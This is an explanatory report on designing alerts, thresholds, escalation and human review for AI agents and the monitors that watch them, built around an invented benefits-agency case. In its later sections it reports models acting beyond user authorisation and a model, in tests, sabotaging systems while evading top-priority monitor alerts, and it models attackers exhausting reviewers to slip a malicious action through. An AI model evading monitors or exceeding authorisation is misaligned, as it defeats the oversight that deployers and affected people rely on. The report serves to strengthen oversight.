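# Automated alerts and emergency review in organisations that run on AI: design, failure and accountability

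## How an automated flag becomes an institutional decision

An automated alert system is software that monitors an activity, picks out events that may need attention and passes them to people or other software that can act on them. Chemical plants and power stations had such systems long before language models existed. It is newer for an organisation, or several linked ones, to have AI do the work, monitor it and sort the resulting warnings. These warnings can pause a program, call a manager out of a meeting or send police to someone's home.

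The work is often done by an AI agent, a language model connected to digital tools that plans a step, carries it out, observes the result and repeats. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the agent in its own work, as distinct from the developer that supplies it. Several steps separate an automated warning from a deployer's decision, and researchers have studied the steps more than the connections between them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations put principles for responsible AI into practice. It finds many mechanisms that detect or document one part of the process, but few that connect a signal from a running system to a person accountable for it.

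### One case, from detection to notification

Suppose a benefits agency that helps tenants with their rent uses an AI agent to correct addresses in tenants' records from letters that landlords send. One morning the agent starts to overwrite the rents as well. Some landlords quote rent by the week, and the agent enters the weekly sum in a field meant for monthly rent, so that night's payments to those tenants will be far too low.

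A separate program, the monitor, reads the log of the agent's actions. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines this kind of monitoring as an automated process that follows an agent while it acts, picks out anomalies, and then either stops the agent or brings in a person. At the benefits agency, the monitor scores the morning's activity for suspicion. The score passes the agency's threshold, so the monitor raises a *flag*, a mark that an automated system puts on an action, account or event to show that it needs review. The flag is not a finding of fault, because nobody yet knows whether the agent is malfunctioning or entering a genuine round of rent changes. An *alert* is the message that carries the flag to a person or to another system.

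The alert joins a queue for *triage*, the first sorting of flags by urgency and credibility, which a person or an AI system can do. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes triage agents in computer security that filter incoming alerts, add facts such as how important the affected machine is, and rank the alerts by priority. The survey's own prototype recommends whether to escalate or close each alert and gives its reasons, but it has read-only access to data. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts a ranking method from aerospace and medical-device engineering that weighs a failure's severity, its probability and how much is exposed to it. Without such a ranking, the paper argues, analysts spend as much effort on a small anomaly as on a critical failure.

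At the benefits agency, the triage system checks which field the agent is changing, how many households the changes affect and when the next payments go out. Partnership on AI lists overwriting data and making financial transactions among the actions that are hard to undo. The agent is overwriting data, and its changes will lead to payments by midnight, so the triage system moves the flag to the top of the queue and sends it to the duty reviewer.

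The review depends heavily on what the reviewer receives. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulates a similar step in the US food-assistance programme. In the simulation, a language model compares the documents in a case file with the caseworker's entries, and each flag identifies one discrepancy. The reviewer either confirms the error and returns the case to the caseworker, or dismisses the flag. Chohlas-Wood assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes and that searching one category of a file without a flag takes ten. He calls the effectiveness of generative AI at this task largely unproven.

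*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that every flag identify the owner of the decision, the outcome at stake, the evidence, the options and a proposed action. The flag should also explain why automation cannot decide, what is paused and what will restart it. At the benefits agency, this might fit on a single page with a sample of the altered rents beside the landlords' letters, the service manager's name, the time of the payment run and a note that the agent is still running.

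How carefully the reviewer reads that page depends partly on how many others she has read that day. *Reviewer capacity* is the number of flags a reviewer can judge in a given time before their judgement gets worse. This reviewer is still below that limit. She opens the letters, sees the words "per week" and confirms the error.

She cannot stop the agent herself, so she passes the flag to the service manager. This is *escalation*, which means passing a flag to someone with more authority or to another organisation. The manager holds the *decision right*, the recognised authority of a named role to take a given decision, such as pausing a system. He gets the reviewer and the head of payments on a call for an *emergency review*, an urgent review by people with the authority to stop, continue or report the activity. They pause the agent, hold back the payments that depend on the altered rents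 and restore the old figures.

The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain what authority means in practice in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. Reviewers need to be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and reverse what it has done. Without those powers, they can approve the agent's actions but do little about them.

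Then someone has to tell the people affected. In the UK, an organisation's unauthorised change to personal information can be a data breach even if it was accidental, according to *What is a data breach?*, a guide from the data-protection regulator, the ICO. Under the ICO's *Personal data breaches* guidance, which is being reviewed after a change in the law, an organisation must report certain breaches to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, where feasible. If a breach is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, the organisation must also tell those people without undue delay. An agency that has not recorded when its staff learned of the error will struggle to show that it met the deadline.

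Early in the morning the agency had warned the city council, which uses the same records, that every entry changed that day was unreliable. The new addresses turn out to be correct, so the agency sends a *cancellation*, a message that withdraws an alert already sent, for the addresses. If the council's own monitor had treated the warning as new evidence and flagged the same tenants, it would have started an *alert cascade*, a sequence in which one alert causes further alerts or responses without new evidence.

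### Who is under watch, and who pays for an error

In the benefits case, AI monitors an AI agent, so the flag falls on software. A false alarm loses the deployer some hours of the agent's work and some of a reviewer's time, and it may also harm tenants if their money is held up. A missed problem harms mostly the tenants. OpenAI uses a similar monitor on its own coding agents. IT Brief UK reports the company's figures for five months: tens of millions of coding sessions monitored, about 1,000 conversations with moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation at the highest level of severity.

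Organisations can also use AI to monitor people, such as chatbot users, pupils on school laptops or claimants. A person who is wrongly flagged may lose an account, face questions from a teacher or go without a payment. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) argues that who bears the consequences of a false accusation or a wrong score depends more on the design of the institution than on the technology. The state bears them in a system built for support, while the recipient does in one built for control. In the earlier example of the wrong rent, Chohlas-Wood's design would send the file back to the caseworker before any money moved. A fraud detector could flag the same discrepancy and leave the tenant to prove that she had declared her rent honestly.

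Dedyaev also expects arrangements to drift towards control, because money saved and violations detected are easy to count within a budget year, but prevented crises are not. A working appeal procedure counteracts this drift by returning to the institution part of the burden of its errors. He bases this on six US state and county cases, which he selected to trace a mechanism, so they are better evidence of how the drift happens than of how common it is.

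Sometimes an agent raises the alarm in the course of other work, without a separate monitor. Suppose the benefits agent, while processing letters, finds signs that the agency discards tenants' appeals unread, and drafts an email to a regulator. A false report could harm the agency and any staff named in the email, while silence about a real abuse could harm the tenants. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider reports by an agent on its user, on the organisation that makes or deploys it, and on other agents. They want such reports to go through an authorised channel, normally internal compliance before an independent auditor or a regulator, with a shortcut for urgent cases. They also want someone to check each report, and protection against false reports and people who try to game the mechanism.

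Their formal scheme covers only reports about the organisation. They treat disclosures about a user as exceptions to confidentiality, partly to prevent what they call "random snitching". The scheme is an untested sketch, and they say the law has not yet settled who is liable for a wrongful report.

### The four outcomes

Whatever a monitor watches, each event is harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or does not.

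| | Monitor raises a flag | Monitor raises no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Event is harmful | Correct flag | Miss |
| Event is harmless | False alarm | Correct silence |

A *false alarm* is a flag on something harmless. A *miss* is a harmful event that the monitor did not flag, or that it flagged and someone wrongly dismissed. The reviewer at the benefits agency could have produced the second kind of miss by herself.

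Four measures describe how often these outcomes occur. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful events that the monitor flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless events that it flags. Lowering the threshold for a flag tends to raise both. The *base rate* is the share of all events that are harmful. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct. It depends on the base rate as well as the monitor, so when harm is rare, even a good monitor may produce mostly false alarms.

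A reviewer can identify a false alarm by examining the flag, but a miss stays hidden until the harm surfaces some other way. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. That is encouraging, but the comparison covers only what employees noticed and chose to report. Some misses would also occur at any threshold. Chohlas-Wood points out that a tool that checks case documents cannot find income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because the documents contain no trace of it.

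### How a correct flag ends in a bad decision

A high detection rate does not guarantee that anyone prevents the harm. In his simulation, Chohlas-Wood also assumes that only 80% of correctly flagged errors are corrected after review. This kind of failure is easy to find in the benefits case.

The reviewer might misread the flag. If the alert had described the activity as "rents updated to match landlords' letters", she could reasonably have taken it for routine work. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of failure between agents that exchange free text, where the sender leaves out a key fact and the receiver guesses it. They propose a fixed set of fields for every handoff. An empty field for the rent period would have prompted her to ask which period the rents covered.

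Delay can be just as harmful. A correct flag lets the reviewer save the payment run if she sees it at ten in the morning, but it is of little use to tenants if she opens it the next day.

Duplicate flags cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the monitor raises a separate flag for every altered record and triage spreads them among several reviewers. Each reviewer may assume a colleague has already called the manager. Or the manager may count forty alerts as forty pieces of evidence, when all of them came from one mistake by one agent.

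A flag may also reach someone who cannot act on it. A help desk may be able to open a ticket about an agent but not pause it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* states that if nobody can name the owner of a decision, escalation cannot end in a verdict for which anyone is accountable. Listing an owner in a table is not enough, because that person also needs regular practice in making the decision.

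### What AI changes in older alarm systems

The classic alarm is simpler. The Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 2* (2011) defines it as a signal, usually a sound with a flashing light and a message, that alerts an operator to a problem requiring attention and a response. Principles for handling such alarms are well established. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, states in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should be relevant to the operator and have a defined response, and that alarm levels should leave enough time to carry it out. These principles also apply to the benefits agency, but AI makes them harder to follow.

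Part of the reason is that an organisation can run many agents at once, and, as Reid and colleagues note, the activity people must oversee grows with the number of agents. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, observe that major regulators and developers now agree that real-time monitoring is needed, but no mature infrastructure exists to do it at the scale at which companies are deploying agents.

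The rule about time to respond is harder to meet when an AI agent acts quickly. An engineer who knows how fast a tank fills can set the alarm level low enough for the operator to reach the valve in time. But an agent may alter hundreds of records while the reviewer is still reading the alert, so the deployer has to give the reviewer time, for instance by delaying the agent's changes.

Many of the new flags also rest on judgement instead of a measured quantity. A pressure alarm goes off at a set pressure, which anyone can check against a second gauge. The security agent in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) instead gathers evidence about an alert and proposes whether it is a true or false positive, citing its evidence and giving a confidence value between 0 and 1. That value is the agent's own rating of how well the evidence supports its conclusion. If the agent uses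 up its allowance of searches, it must reach a conclusion from whatever it has found, and it reports that conclusion in the same format as one reached within the limit. As a useful safeguard, the design distinguishes evidence that an activity is harmless from a search that returned nothing.

Finally, AI systems now monitor other AI systems. Unlike a pressure gauge on a tank, a monitor may share the weaknesses of the agent it watches, because both may run on the same model or on closely related ones. Reid and colleagues warn that models with a common origin tend to share blind spots, and that an AI judge is a weak check on a system whose errors match its own. If the benefits agency's monitor had also treated the weekly rents as monthly, the new figures would have matched the letters, and comparing them would have raised no flag.

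## Setting the threshold: how many flags will be wrong

The benefits agency's monitor raised a flag because its suspicion score passed a threshold that someone had chosen. If the threshold is too low, reviewers spend their day on harmless activity, and if it is too high, wrong rents go through to the payment run. A deployer can estimate in advance how many flags will be wrong at a given threshold.

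### Precision and the base rate

Take a batch of N events, and write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. The batch contains N × b harmful events, and the monitor flags N × b × d of them. It also contains N × (1 − b) harmless events, and the monitor flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

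precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models predict harmful behaviour by agents, uses the same formula to correct for the unrealistic mix of cases in a test set.

Suppose an organisation's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful actions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Since 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, precision is about 0.9%, and reviewers will open about 111 false flags for every correct one.

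Computer-security teams have had this problem for decades. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, credit Axelsson with formally describing it as the base-rate fallacy. They also cite a measurement from one large security operation, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

Published precision figures can mislead a buyer, because test sets often contain far more failures than real work does. In one test in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 144 of 165 agent runs were failures, and precision was 97% or higher. The paper recalculates precision for a detector that catches 63% of failures with a 10% false-alarm rate. If 5% of runs fail, precision is 25%; if 1% fail, it is 6%. A buyer should ask for the detection rate and the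 false-alarm rate, and work out the precision from their own failure rate.

The buyer should also ask what counts as one event, such as a single action or a whole session. If a monitor flags each harmless action with an independent probability of 1%, then 63% of harmless sessions with 100 actions will contain at least one flag. In practice flags tend to cluster, which lowers that share. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector for tool calls that leak data, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls. Flags appeared in 59% of episodes, compared with the roughly 69% expected if they had been independent. A deployer that halts whole sessions needs a threshold set and tested per session.

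### Adding a second check

A second check on the flagged actions can greatly improve precision. In the invented example, if the check keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, 81 correct flags and about 100 false ones remain, so precision rises to about 45%. The check also causes nine more misses, bringing the total to 19.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors. The second check's 1% false-alarm rate has to hold for the 9,999 harmless actions that the first check wrongly flagged, which are probably the most suspicious-looking harmless actions of the day. A rate measured on ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how often the second check will wrongly flag these actions. The table shows the results if the second check repeats more of the first check's mistakes and still keeps 81 correct flags.

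| Share of false flags that the second check keeps | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 | 45% |
| 10% | about 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 50% | about 5,000 | 1.6% |

Two checks that use similar models could easily end up in the lower rows. Suppose hundreds of landlords raise their rents on the same day in April. A monitor that reads only the agent's log may flag the burst of changes, and a second copy of the same model will probably flag it for the same reason. A check that reads the landlords' letters would clear the changes.

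Similar models also tend to miss the same things. The second check cannot recover these misses because it receives only what the first one flagged. To recover them, the organisation would have to run both monitors on every action and flag whatever either one picks out. If the monitors had equal error rates and their errors were independent, this would cut misses from ten a day to about one and roughly double the false alarms, but all ten misses would remain if both monitors missed the same actions.

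A second check can still be useful when it runs on the same model as the first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on the actions of the company's coding agent. A fast stage is told to err towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the fast one flags. Both use the same model and the same prompt, apart from the final instruction. On 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff, the fast stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and the full pipeline only 0.4%, so the slower stage kept about one false flag in twenty. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the fast stage alone to 17% with the full pipeline. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The company found no prompt change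 whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Developers can also make the checks less alike. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from what the classifier reads, so that they cannot persuade it to approve an action. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains the model to handle dangerous biology requests safely and separately trains the classifiers that screen conversations, to "decorrelate" the two safeguards.

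### The cost rule

Precision alone cannot tell a deployer whether a flag is worth raising, because a miss may cost far more than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that an event is harmful, given everything the monitor has to go on. Raising a flag has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Raising no flag has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. The flag is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

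p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is a 1/51 chance, or about 2%, that a flag is correct. By this standard, the organisation in the invented example should not send the first monitor's flags straight to people. If each false alarm does one unit of harm, the 9,999 false alarms do 9,999 units, while the 90 correct flags prevent 4,500. After the second check, the false alarms do about 100 units of harm and the correct flags prevent 4,050.

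The rule applies to each flag separately. A queue with a precision of 45% can still contain many flags with less than a 2% chance of being correct, and raising the threshold to remove them would be a net benefit. The rule also assumes that a correct flag prevents the whole harm. If review corrects only 80% of the errors it receives, as Chohlas-Wood assumed in his simulation, a correct flag saves 40 units instead of 50 and the threshold rises to about 2.4%. Finally, p has to be a real probability. A score of 0.02 can be treated as a 2% chance of harm only after someone has checked past events with that score and found that about 2% were harmful.

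Many organisations cannot put a figure on how bad a miss or a false alarm is. They can instead set a maximum false-alarm rate and choose the threshold that catches the most harm within it, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends starting from the number of alerts that a team can handle. Both approaches are practical, but they imply an unstated judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose reviewers have time for 200 flags a day, and the lowest-ranked of those has a 10% chance of being correct. The organisation is then treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If its managers believe the true figure is 50, they need more reviewers or a better monitor.

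### Who should set the ratio

Any ratio reflects a judgement about whose losses count. A vendor loses customers if its monitor keeps interrupting them, and it may suffer little of the harm when the monitor misses something at a customer's site, so it has a reason to prefer fewer flags unless it expects a miss to make the news. A reviewer loses time to every false alarm, but she may also be blamed if she dismisses a flag and harm follows, so she may want few flags and still escalate most of those she gets.

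The person flagged would choose a different threshold again. A tenant wrongly suspected of fraud could lose a month's rent. If she thinks a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed fraud, she would set the threshold at 80%.

What a flag triggers matters as much as who bears the consequences of an error. Anthropic reports that a false alarm in Claude Code usually leads to a single retry, because the agent looks for another way to do the task. The same false-alarm rate would be hard to defend if each flag stopped a benefit payment or sent police to a user's home. Anthropic also concedes that a 17% miss rate may be worse for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, although it is clearly better than having no checks.

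The deployer is better placed than the vendor to set the ratio, because it knows what its flags trigger. The person with authority over the response should set it, record the reasons and consult the people whom the monitor may flag, since their losses do not appear in the deployer's accounts. That person should also check the false-alarm rate for each group, because a rate of 1% across all tenants could hide a rate of 5% among those who pay by the week. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* suggests a limit for each group as one option, but several of its own test suites had too few cases to calibrate one.

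### Severity levels

A deployer also needs severity levels with different thresholds, because one ratio will not suit events as different as a misspelt address and a leaked tenant database.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 10 that the company used to grade coding sessions after its safety system had flagged them. A reversible action confined to the user's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. The scale covers reversibility and reach. A live alert system should also take account of the speed of the harm, because that determines how long a reviewer has to act. An invented scale for the benefits agency might look like this:

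| Level | Reversibility | Reach | Time until harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff can undo it in minutes | One household | Weeks | A misspelt address |
| 2 | Staff can undo it in a day | Dozens of households | Days | Letters queued for the wrong tenants |
| 3 | Staff can undo only part of it | Hundreds of households | Hours | Wrong rents before tonight's payments |
| 4 | Nobody can undo it | Every tenant on file | Minutes | The tenant database on its way to an outside address |

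If an event falls under different levels in different columns, the agency should use the highest. Each level can then have its own threshold, based on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The threshold is about 17% if a miss is 5 times as bad, and about 0.1% if it is 1,000 times as bad.

This works only if the monitor scores severity and confidence separately. A single risk score of 6 out of 10 might stand for a near-certain spelling mistake in many addresses or a slight chance of a leaked database. The addresses can wait until next week, but someone should check the database at once. Separate scores also let a reviewer change one without the other. Reading the landlords' letters raises or lowers her confidence that the rents are wrong, but it doesn't change how much harm wrong rents would do. Anthropic kept a second scale for how explicitly the user had asked for an action, which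 separates harm the user requested from harm the agent caused on its own initiative.

OpenAI grades the behaviour of its agents from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Level 4 applies when the monitor classifies the behaviour as part of a broader misaligned plan, which a reviewer will find harder to verify than a deletion. All Level 4 flags so far have been false alarms or have come from synthetic tests.

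The company's figures show why levels are useful. In a simulated environment, it had GPT-6 Astra continue 54,218 coding tasks recorded from its own staff. The monitor put flags of level 1 or 2 on 13.62% of the tasks, or about 7,400, and flags of level 3 or above on 34. In an unranked queue, those 34 would be easy to overlook. They may also include false alarms, since a monitor with a false-alarm rate of just 0.05% would raise about 27 flags on the same number of harmless tasks.

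An alert system can also miss a serious problem by ranking it too low. OpenAI's live system gives each problem a priority, and the highest priority pages the security team. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its systems and hide the sabotage from the monitors, the model sometimes avoided triggering a highest-priority alert.

### Testing a threshold on past cases

Before putting a threshold into use, the deployer can run the monitor on past events with known outcomes and count the correct flags, false alarms and misses at several settings. Ndichu and colleagues recommend splitting these records by date, for instance developing the filter on the older 70% and testing it on the newer 30%. With a random split, the monitor could learn from events that happened after the ones it is tested on, which is impossible in real use.

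The test needs two samples. Ordinary traffic in its natural proportions gives the false-alarm rate and the number of flags to expect each day, but it contains very few harmful events. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of 100 natural items containing two defects, where a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A second sample with extra harmful cases gives a steadier estimate of the detection rate, but the deployer must reweight the results to the real base rate before calculating precision.

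A small test with no false alarms does not show that the true rate is close to zero. *CertClaim* (2026) compares ways to check whether a coding service runs the model it claims to. One method raised no false alarms in 42 honest cases, but the 95% interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result) extends to 8.4%. In *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), a filter raised no false alarms in 10,000 cases, which lowers the upper limit to about 0.04%. But those cases came from templates, and the paper notes that they cannot show how the filter performs on hostile material it was not tuned for. The test method can also distort the result. An additional monitor in the same study raised many false alarms because the test sent requests at a suspicious speed.

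Deployers usually have thousands of harmless cases and only a handful of harmful ones, so they know their false-alarm rate much more precisely than their detection rate. In the auto mode test, the 0.4% false-alarm rate has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% miss rate, about nine misses in 52 cases, has a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%.

Anyone who adjusts a monitor after a test needs new cases for the next test. Anthropic strengthened its classifier against attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had shared with it, and Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks in this set that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

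After launch, random checks of unflagged activity are a poor way to find misses when harm is rare. In the invented example, the first monitor misses ten harmful actions among about 990,000 unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 99,000 unflagged actions to expect to find one harmful one. Checking events that scored just below the threshold is likely to find more. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic alongside tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

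### Measured rates

Tests from 2026 give very different rates, even for the same product. In one test of Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of these commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much harsher test that varied how much an action could affect and how risky its environment was.

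Other studies test language models as monitors of recorded agent runs. *StepShield* (2026) compares a model that judges an agent's actions with a program that matches fixed patterns. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) asks three recent models whether an agent made a decision that its user should know about. *AgentForesight* (2026) measures how often a monitor raises the alarm at the right step of an unsafe run, which is a stricter test than whether it detects that something went wrong.

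| Source | Monitor and test cases | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Auto mode; 52 real unauthorised actions and 10,000 staff tool calls | 83% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | Auto mode; 1,053 planted commands | 89% | Not reported |
| BestHub | Auto mode; 253 actions in a stress test | 19% | 19.8% |
| *StepShield* | Model as judge; 8.1% of cases harmful | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| *StepShield* | Pattern matcher; same cases | 86% | 78% |
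| *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* | Three models given raw records; 50 cases of each kind per benchmark | 46–90% | 22–88% |
| *AgentForesight* | Small model trained for the task | 59.5% (right step) | 2.4% |

The BestHub figures are second-hand, and a Claude model first judged which actions were harmful before people checked its judgements. The figures also include actions that auto mode never sends to its classifier, such as edits to files inside the user's project, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among the actions it does send. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while the stress test may have contained more doubtful cases, so neither result predicts how auto mode would perform on another organisation's work.

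The choice of cases matters just as much in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, where GPT-5.6 Luna had a false-alarm rate of 28% on one benchmark and 88% on another. General-purpose models also did badly in *AgentForesight*. GPT-4.1 raised false alarms on 86% of safe runs, and one small open model did so on 98%.

*StepShield* calculates that at a base rate of 8.1%, which it calls realistic, its model judge would have a precision of about 60%, against 9% for the pattern matcher. At the invented example's base rate of one harmful action in 10,000, the same judge's precision would be about 0.2%.

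## Providing enough human review

Every flag takes up a reviewer's time, whether or not it is correct. In the invented example, the second check leaves 181 flags a day. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to open the records, judge the flag and note her reasons, those flags take about 30 hours of work a day. A reviewer who has six hours a day for flags and spends at most 80% of that time reviewing can do 4.8 hours, so the organisation needs seven reviewers. Without the second check, the 10,089 flags would need about 280 reviewers, even if each reviewed for the full six hours.

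Agents also differ in how much human review they need, and their accuracy is a poor guide to the amount. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For an organisation with 1,000 tasks a day, that difference would mean 96 more reviews a day, or 16 hours of work at ten minutes each.

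### Why reviewers need spare time

The 80% limit leaves some slack because flags arrive unevenly. Suppose they arrive at random, and one reviewer deals with them in order, some quickly and some slowly. The simplest queue formula gives the average time from a flag's arrival to the reviewer's decision:

mean time in system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

A reviewer who takes ten minutes per flag has a service rate of six an hour.

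| Flags arriving per hour | Reviewer's load | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Raising the rate from 5 flags an hour to 5.7 adds 14% to the work and more than triples the average delay. Even at five an hour, about one flag in seven takes more than two hours to clear. That could be too long for a flag on tonight's payments, so urgent flags need to go to the front of the queue. These figures are long-run averages. A reviewer at 95% load who starts with an empty queue will not build up a three-hour delay in one morning, but the delay grows as unfinished flags carry over from one day to the next.

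*SARC* (2026), a proposed architecture for controlling AI agents, gives the formula for several reviewers who share a queue:

mean wait before review = P(wait) / (number of reviewers × service rate − arrival rate)

P(wait) is the probability that every reviewer is busy when a flag arrives. If the 181 flags come in over the reviewers' six hours, slightly more than 30 arrive each hour. Five reviewers can clear only 30 an hour, so their backlog would keep growing. With six reviewers, the average flag waits about six minutes before someone opens it, and with seven it waits less than two.

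Sharing one queue matters as much as adding the seventh reviewer. If each of the seven had a separate queue, the average flag would take about 35 minutes from arrival to decision instead of 12, because some reviewers would sit idle while flags waited for others.

Real queues will usually be worse than these figures, because one faulty agent can set off many flags at once. Seven reviewers can handle about 12 flags an hour beyond the normal flow, so a sudden batch of 60 would take them five hours to clear.

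*SARC* compares the expected wait with the time in which someone can still undo the action without added cost. If the wait is longer, the escalation comes too late, however good the reviewer is. In the paper's example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager and is refused if none responds. If managers took ten minutes over each order, many orders would expire even with a short queue.

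All these formulas assume that a reviewer works as well on her sixtieth flag of the day as on her first. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a mathematical model of when an AI system should pass work to people, also assumes that human work is perfect and constant. It lists fatigue as a subject for future research because too much escalation might make reviewers less accurate as well as slower.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

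Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes fatigue in the calculation. The study uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. They include 54 ambiguous actions (such as installing a software package), 23 disguised or hostile ones (such as a deletion command hidden in encoded text) and 12 that look alarming but are harmless. Turan labelled 42 of the 125 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

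A guard program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It allows actions that score below a threshold and escalates the others to a person.

Turan tested how contestable the labels were by having a language model label the same actions in three personas: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. The majority verdict matched Turan's own label 74% of the time. Human reviewers might agree more or less than three versions of a prompt do, but a deployer should expect competent reviewers to disagree about some flags.

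Turan then assigned a cost to each combination of label and decision.

| Turan's label | Guard allows the action | Guard escalates it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these costs and a reviewer who never makes a mistake, the cheapest policy was to escalate almost everything. To stop every dangerous action, the guard also had to stop nearly every safe one.

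The answer changes once the reviewer can tire. Turan gives her reliability, the probability that she catches a dangerous action, as:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of flags she has reviewed and C is her capacity. If C is 25, she catches every dangerous action up to the 25th flag, and her catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further flag. It reaches 50% at the 50th flag and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

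| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best escalation rate was 64–72%. At higher rates, the extra flags on safe actions tired the reviewer before she reached some of the dangerous ones.

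The fatigue curve is an assumption, one author assigned the labels, and Turan tested no people. Turan acknowledges this and points out that the result follows directly from assuming that the reviewer gets steadily worse.

The percentages also reflect an unusual set of cases. Even a perfect guard would have escalated 66% of the 125 actions, because that share needed approval or blocking. In the invented example, only one action in 10,000 is harmful. The reviewer also tires even at the best rate. With a capacity of 25, she still reviews 80 actions, and she catches only a fifth of the dangerous ones among the last fifteen or so. Turan's guard was so weak on these cases that having an exhausted reviewer was still better than having no reviewer.

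An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. Turan simulates a malicious action buried in a stream of harmless ones, again with a capacity of 25. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it escalates 26%, the attack fails until the stream reaches about 100 actions. By 250 actions, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time under either policy, so escalating fewer routine actions delays the attack but doesn't stop it.

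### How people perform under load

*Alert fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, especially when most are false. It can lead a reviewer to dismiss a correct flag because the last thirty were wrong. She may also close a correct flag because the triage system rated it harmless. This is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated output too much and stop forming an independent view.

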